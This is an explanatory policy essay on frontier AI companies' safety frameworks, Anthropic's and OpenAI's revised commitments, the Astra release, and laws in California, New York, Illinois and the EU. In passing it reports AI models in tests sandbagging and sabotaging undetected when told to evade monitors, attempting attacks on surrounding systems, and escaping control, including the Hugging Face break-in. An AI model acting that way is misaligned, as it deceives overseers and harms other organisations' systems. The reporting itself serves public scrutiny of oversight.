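Scoring from public evidence penalises companies for secrecy that security may require. A company that published a full account of how it protects its weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each of the three weight security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. The need for secrecy also can't explain why half the companies scored zero on rewards for finding flaws, or why Mistral has no published framework. The objection is strongest for weight security, where scores are lowest, so the 17% score is poor evidence of how well companies protect their weights. The AI Safety Index doesn't try to assess those protections, because companies disclose so little about them.

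Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. A company that describes a procedure in detail and then ignores it will score well until somebody finds out.

Another problem is that SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Frontier AI has no comparable record. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and accepts that good AI risk management may need practices that don't exist yet. A zero for not stating the probability of a catastrophe may therefore reflect the state of the science as much as the company's attitude. But seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, and checking whether staff followed a written procedure requires no new science.

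Flexible wording can also be sensible in a document that helps a company learn. SaferAI concludes that current frameworks are more useful for this than for external accountability. A company that presented its framework only as a working document could reasonably object to being marked down for vagueness. The objection is weaker for companies that cite their frameworks as evidence that the public can trust them.

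The scorers have interests of their own. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third, ahead of Meta's, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. Three of the study's authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also co-wrote the proposal that the scoring criteria come from, so a company that follows their advice will tend to score well whether or not the advice is good.

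The Future of Life Institute, which produces the Index, also campaigns on AI. Its other recent projects include the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human. Poor grades support its argument that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. The institute left the grading to outside experts and screened them for conflicts of interest, but it also chose the experts and compiled the evidence they used. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

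Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three exercises, which would be unlikely if the rankings mainly reflected one group's preferences. But the results are not fully independent, because companies that publish a lot score better in all three, and the Index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its section on frameworks.

Readers can at least check much of the work. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 of its scores, with quotations from the frameworks, and Wang and colleagues published a justification for each of their 480 scores. A company that considers a score unfair can point to the passage it thinks the researchers misread. It would have more trouble challenging a grade in the Index, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

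## What happens to a commitment when keeping it is costly?

Many of the promises companies have kept cost them little. A developer has commercial reasons to describe what its model can do, and rewarding people who find flaws costs little compared with a training run. Delaying a model costs far more, because customers, investors and staff may move to a rival that continues development. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Six months later, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule to a model it wanted to release.

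### Why each developer might drop its safeguards

Suppose two developers, A and B, are building equally capable models. Each can keep or drop safeguards that slow it down. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, taking into account its profits, its influence and the danger to itself.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
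| A drops its safeguards | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its safeguards, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping its own. A therefore does better by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both kept their safeguards. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. The table leaves out the public, who would bear much of the harm.

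A developer can make a commitment that binds it only if its rivals accept comparable limits. Suppose A and B each promise to keep their safeguards for as long as the other does. If each can see whether the other has kept its promise, A can no longer get the payoff of 4 that comes from dropping its safeguards while B keeps them, because B would respond by dropping its own. A now has to choose between 3, if both keep their safeguards, and 1, if both drop them, so it keeps its safeguards.

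The promise stops working if the companies can't check on each other. Let p be the probability that B notices when A secretly drops its safeguards, and q the probability that B wrongly accuses A when A has kept them. If A keeps its safeguards, it expects 3(1 − q), because a false accusation leaves it with 0. If A secretly drops them, it expects 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Keeping them is the better choice only if

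p − q > 1/3.

If B catches 60% of secret breaches and makes a false accusation 10% of the time, A expects 2.7 from keeping its safeguards and 2.2 from dropping them. If B is only guessing, it accuses A equally often whether or not A cheats (p equals q), so A does better by cheating, however suspicious B is. The one-third threshold comes from the invented payoffs, but with any payoffs of this kind B needs evidence that distinguishes a careful rival from a careless one. Companies can test each other's public models, but they can't see how a rival protects its weights or what its unreleased models are doing.

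A conditional promise also works only if the rival wants joint restraint. If B thinks the danger is slight, it might assign a value of only 0.5 to both keeping their safeguards. B would then prefer that both drop them, and A's promise would give B no reason to keep its own. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision, thinks the real race is closer to this case, and that some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as a chance to overtake.

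### How Anthropic's promise changed

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original promise to pause included an exception. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

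The table, based mainly on the change log in Anthropic's current policy, lists selected changes in each version.

| Version | Main changes relevant here |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; no fixed sixfold margin in testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the present one |
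| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new conditional delays, Risk Reports and Roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
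| 3.4, July 2026 | New definition of the research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed a fully unredacted Risk Report |

Some of these changes strengthened the policy, and several of the looser rules came with reasonable explanations. The timing of version 2.2 still looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard.

Under its old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with what it is willing to do alone, and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are also careful. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable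 level. It did not lower the protections it already had in place.

The new policy's two conditional promises to delay, in Appendix A, cover only models past the research threshold. Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

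These promises don't cover the case that caused the problem. If four companies have similar models and one of them is careless, Anthropic doesn't have to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. It also doesn't have to delay when it is unsure about its rivals, because both promises require clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. In the calculation above, p may be little higher than q.

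### The arguments over the revision

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky's defence relies more on flaws in the old policy. The next levels of security and jailbreak resistance were so demanding that meeting them might have required a pause of several years. The top security level in RAND's scale, for instance, is not currently achievable. Anthropic's staff therefore knew that declaring a model over the threshold for these requirements could badly damage the company, which put pressure on them to find that it wasn't. Karnofsky does not think this led the company to make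 unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to act. When Anthropic activated its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a long period of uncertainty might look alarmist and make its rivals more attractive to investors.

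Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the views are their own. They disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They think it could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

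The most serious objection to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause is that the public lost a warning signal. A company that stops selling its best product gives strong evidence that it believes its own warnings. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than some critics because they never thought a pause was likely.

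Anthropic also gave people who relied on its pause commitment less reason to trust its other promises, including the new ones. Many readers thought the commitment was binding despite the exception, and the company did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The collective action argument is convincing against a pause of several years by one company. It is weaker against a short delay, which might reduce a developer's sales without removing it from the frontier. The argument also depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Every developer can believe this about itself, and each has a financial reason to. If Anthropic is right that only joint action will work, it should be campaigning hard for regulation. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of what its own argument requires.

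### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by keeping a strict rule but making an exception if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to first confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would then have to announce any adjustment to the rule and share information to show that it remained more protective than the rival, though the framework doesn't specify who would receive that information.

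A promise of stronger safeguards that requires the company to announce any exception has an advantage over Anthropic's approach, because the announcement gives critics a date and a decision to challenge. A company that never made the promise can continue without announcing anything.

The limits on the exception are loose, however. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its filters drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. Once one dangerous model is on the market, almost any company can argue that its own adds little risk. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

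OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. Astra instead tested OpenAI's rule on what the company must do when a model reaches the Critical level.

### Astra and the duty to halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI feared that such a model could attack the company's own infrastructure as well as military and industrial systems. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level.

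| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating; pauses Astra work that fails its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold; announces a rewrite of the framework |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run |
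| 1 September | Confirms the rating and judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because the model was probably Critical and OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. OpenAI instead told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Training and testing that met the new security requirements went ahead.

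On a looser reading, the duty to halt began only when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI announced that conclusion on 1 September together with the safeguards it considered necessary, so the required halt could have lasted no time at all. Until then, the framework required only extra protection for a model that OpenAI expected to reach Critical, which the company provided. A rule that allows both readings gives the company a lot of freedom when it has the most to lose.

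The precautions still came at what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of research tasks remained paused on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also block some legitimate work by customers trying to fix their own security flaws.

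Before release, OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard or impossible hacking task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

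Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI disclosed this on the day of release and said that its evidence came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide. But monitoring was one of OpenAI's main protections, and the company released Astra knowing that this protection had weakened in one important respect. A written Critical standard might have specified how well monitoring had to work before release.

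The episode is the best evidence so far that a framework can slow a leading company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI announced its concerns the day after its staff reached their conclusion, and the framework gave them an agreed category and a reason to act quickly. But the break-in at Hugging Face had already embarrassed the company and led to the two-week stop, so the framework doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

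Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's safety reviews always end in a release. But both cases tested only whether the company would delay particular models. Anthropic gave up its promise because it feared a pause that might last for years, and no company has yet kept a promise when doing so risked a pause that long.

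### What makes a promise hard to revise?

A promise that a company can revise still has some value if weakening it is slow, public or embarrassing. Advance notice would mainly make weakening slower and more public, but the leading companies have hardly tried it. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework on the day it took effect, and OpenAI's legal document allows the company to publish changes up to 30 days after making them. A company could promise two months' notice before loosening a rule and still tighten one immediately. Staff, evaluators and customers would then have time to object while the old rule was still in force.

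Publishing reasons has worked better. Anthropic's change log explains most of its important revisions. Because Anthropic explained its view of the race, Williams and Freund could point out what that view implied about regulation. But they found no explanation in version 3.0 for removing nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic's rules require it to record what changed but not why.

Approval by a board or trust is harder to assess. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company revised the policy eight times in under three years, but it publishes only the versions it adopts, so outsiders can't tell whether the board or the Trust ever blocked or softened a proposal. The process does cause some delay, since Karnofsky had pushed for the 2026 rewrite for about a year.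 The Trust would be a stronger check if Anthropic needed its consent to loosen a rule. At present, the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals, but it can't veto changes to the policy that sets this requirement.

Loss of reputation has had a limited effect. Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic added that it might still pause in cases its conditional promises did not cover. Criticism may have prompted the addition, although Anthropic described the changes in the later version as mostly clarifications. The addition did not restore the old promise. OpenAI changed its conduct more after the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim and was easy for the public to understand. Few people will notice when a company rewrites a long policy document, so a rewrite does less damage to its reputation.

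### Is an honest weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, and probably fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even if this was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, because a commitment that a company won't follow misleads everyone who relies on it.

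If companies won't stop at a dangerous point, saying so also helps governments plan for it. Legislators who expect companies to stop may see little need for a law.

The argument for the stronger promise is that it can change a company's behaviour long before anyone breaks it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making jailbreak protection a priority across Anthropic, and thinks the company would otherwise have achieved less. Employees could point to a public goal when other teams had different priorities. If the company later broke the promise by releasing a model, the public would learn that something serious had happened, whereas a company that had already lowered its promise could release the same model without breaking its word. Some of the people who predict that a strong promise "won't be followed" would also decide whether to follow it.

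For a pause with no foreseeable end, the weaker promise is better. Few people believed that Anthropic would stop for years while its rivals continued, and a promise that the company itself considers unwise is a poor basis for planning. A stronger promise makes more sense for shorter delays, because a leading company can exercise some restraint without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI, for example, slowed its work for several weeks in 2026 and still released the model.

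Anthropic could have committed to delay for up to three months any model that failed the company's own safety standard, whatever its competitors did. It could have kept this promise at limited cost, and outsiders could easily have checked whether it had waited. But the company could still have withdrawn the promise just before it had to keep it, unless someone outside the company had to agree to the change.

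## Which commitments are now law, and who can enforce them?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each made parts of the voluntary frameworks compulsory. The largest developers must write and follow a safety framework, either now or from January 2027, depending on the jurisdiction. But in the American states, a company still largely decides how strict its framework is, and California lets it loosen a rule without approval.

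*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the EU's code and the Seoul pledge. Under all nine, developers must write a framework, assess each model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, even if redacted. Legislators took much of this from the companies. California's legislature wrote in its law that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

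California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, in September 2024. A year later he signed a less strict bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes this law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the first American law on frontier AI safety. Legislators had narrowed it to meet opposition. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

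| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, with the same revenue threshold | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates a model |
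| What they publish or file | Framework; a report with each new model; regular summaries of internal risks to the state | Framework and model information, much as in California | Framework and model reports to the regulator; summaries for the public where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
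| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on severe risks | No rules of its own | EU whistleblower directive |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

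### What California requires

The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets duties for two groups. Everyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, need a framework, and only they face penalties. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore ignore its duties without risking a fine under the Act.

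A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security and internal use. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The public can't get the summaries sent to the Office through a records request, but a government body now regularly receives information about models that companies use before releasing them. Companies previously chose whether to share this information.

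The Act's rules on incidents are narrow. Most types of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. An incident in which a model breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody will usually not qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and that Wiener considers this a mistake.

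### Breaking a framework, or weakening it first

SB 53 doesn't specify the standards or methods a framework must contain, but a company must follow the ones it sets out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law requires a framework to cover the security of model weights, for example, but a company that described poor security would comply as long as it did what it described.

Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing for any model that reaches its biological weapons threshold, but the company releases such a model after one week of testing.

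The company has failed to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. If the company also claimed to have followed its framework, that could be a second violation, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. It also doesn't let the Attorney General stop the release or have the model withdrawn.

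The Attorney General would first have to learn of a violation. The company must summarise the role of outside testers, but its summary might leave out how long they had to test. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

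A fine of this size might not deter a company even if it were certain to be caught. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. If releasing the model three weeks early raised revenue by just 0.1% during those weeks, the increase would cover the maximum fine for one violation. Damage to the company's reputation, which the law doesn't determine, could cost far more.

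Now suppose that on 1 March, a week before releasing the model, the company replaces "four weeks of outside testing" in its framework with "appropriate outside testing". It has 30 days from the change to publish the new framework with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. The Attorney General might argue that the old version was binding until the company published the new one, or that leaving the old one online misled the public. The text doesn't settle this, but a careful company could avoid the argument by publishing the new version before the release.

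Under SB 53, a company therefore may not break its own safety rules, but it may weaken them if it does so publicly. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic went further and kept its stricter rules out of the law's reach. In Gallagher's view, the separate compliance document that Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect sets out tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause by changing its voluntary policy, not the compliance document.

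The Act partly covers voluntary policies, because it bans false statements by developers about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could be liable for claiming to follow a voluntary policy it had abandoned, but not for abandoning the policy openly.

### Who can speak up

SB 53 has no inspectors, so whistleblowers matter more. It protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about each one.

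The whistleblower protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who saw a model escape its test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

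Whatever the facts of the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, the Act doesn't protect a disclosure to METR, because outside evaluators are not on its list of people an employee may tell. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list, with rules on keeping trade secrets confidential.

### New York and Illinois go further

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, law firm alert, 2026). The amendment defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and lowers the penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

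The most important remaining difference is who enforces the law. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules and will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Staff who oversee these companies year-round can learn which terms are too vague and tighten them without a new statute. California's legislators removed a similar rulemaking power for their Attorney General from their bill. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

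In July 2026, Illinois passed its own law and became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the example above, an auditor could discover that testers had one week instead of four. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have little to check. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to follow.

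### In the EU, a regulator can reject a framework

The EU's AI Act sets part of the standard itself. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. CSIS finds that the EU's law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's.

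The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework within five working days of confirming it. It also sends a detailed report on each model it puts on the market. The public may see only summaries, so Europeans could learn less from published documents than Californians do, even though their regulator learns much more.

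If the company in the example replaced four weeks of testing with "appropriate" testing, it would have to send the new version to the AI Office. The Commission could demand information, test the model itself and conclude that the company was no longer doing enough to reduce the risk. It could then require better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

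These powers are useful only if the regulator can tell an adequate framework from an inadequate one, and the code's references to the "state of the art" don't fully define what is adequate. The AI Office also needs enough expert staff to contradict a company that knows its own models far better. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how strictly it will use them.

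### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the misalignment safeguards OpenAI's framework required for a model with High hacking ability. Fortune and Gallagher report that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Gallagher adds that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the framework and found no ambiguity.

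The case shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's written commitments, because the company can defend itself by pointing to its own poor drafting. Contract law often interprets an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule. Only the Attorney General can ask a court to impose the Act's penalties, and his later suit against OpenAI is mainly about a different event.

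That suit followed the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, the day six companies signed the Accord, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This choice makes sense because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still argue that OpenAI breached SB 53. The state can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas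 SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its models had escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out over something every major laboratory had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

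The investigation has already made new information public. The state reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure alone doesn't show how serious those cases were, and Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Even a prosecutor with legal powers may have to fight for months to get evidence that METR could obtain by agreement. However, OpenAI can end that agreement, unlike the lawsuit.

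The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also looking at companies' promises. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC can bring a case over a voluntary promise. It has to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. If a company advertised that it monitored every test and then left some unwatched, the agency could compare the statement with the records. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions would be much harder to prove false. For a first deception, the FTC usually seeks an order, and the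 company faces fines if it violates that order.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the private plaintiffs in the class action over the Hugging Face break-in can't collect them.

Deception law punishes a company for promising more than it does, so the easiest way to avoid liability is to promise less. SB 53 creates the same incentive. A minimum standard would limit that incentive, because a company could not escape the standard by rewriting its own framework.

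### The case against more mandates

Some supporters of SB 53 think it is an advantage that the law does not specify standards. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, makes a similar case and would let technologists take the lead. Recent history partly supports them. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research twice in 2026, so a statute that fixed the first definition would soon have been out of date.

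But SB 53 itself became outdated in less than a year, when its definition of an incident did not cover the first serious break-ins by AI models. The problem in both cases is a definition that nobody can quickly change. New York's rule-making office is one solution. Gallagher favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which the government would decide what results it wanted and competing, government-licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods.

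Cost is a better argument against mandatory audits than against requiring companies to publish a framework and summarise their tests, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford. Audits cost more and need specialists, who are scarce. If hundreds of small developers had to hire auditors, the few good auditors would have less time for the most dangerous models. The revenue thresholds largely prevent this, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

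Large companies may also support regulation because it hurts their rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and could improve its image after the break-in. OpenAI's motives don't determine whether the proposal is good. A rule that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue does little to keep out start-ups, whereas a costly licence for every developer might keep them out.

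Capture can also happen when people move between companies, government and the groups that advise it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are a reason for governments to pay well and to restrict officials from working on matters that involve a recent or future employer. They don't show that anyone gave biased advice, and a state that wants expert staff has to hire from the same small group as the companies.

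The last objection is that the rules conflict. So far their differences mostly add work, since a company can meet the shortest deadline and send the same report to every regulator. After an incident with a victim, a developer might have 72 hours to notify New York, 15 days to notify California and a different deadline in Europe, and each defines a reportable incident differently. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The burden would grow if states began to require incompatible tests or safeguards.

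### Federal law at the end of 2026

Congress could replace state AI laws with one national law, but it has not passed one. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's and New York's laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

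In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with federal law. Gallagher objects that the proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, minimum standards or independent checks. If Congress had adopted it in that form, fewer of the companies' own promises would have legally bound them than before.

The administration became more cautious after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to show that such models were safe before releasing them. The order Trump issued in June set up only a voluntary system for giving the government early access. Yet CSIS reports that on 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and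 another Anthropic model, Fable. Washington can evidently act quickly against a particular model, but it has no general standard that companies could use to predict when it will do so.

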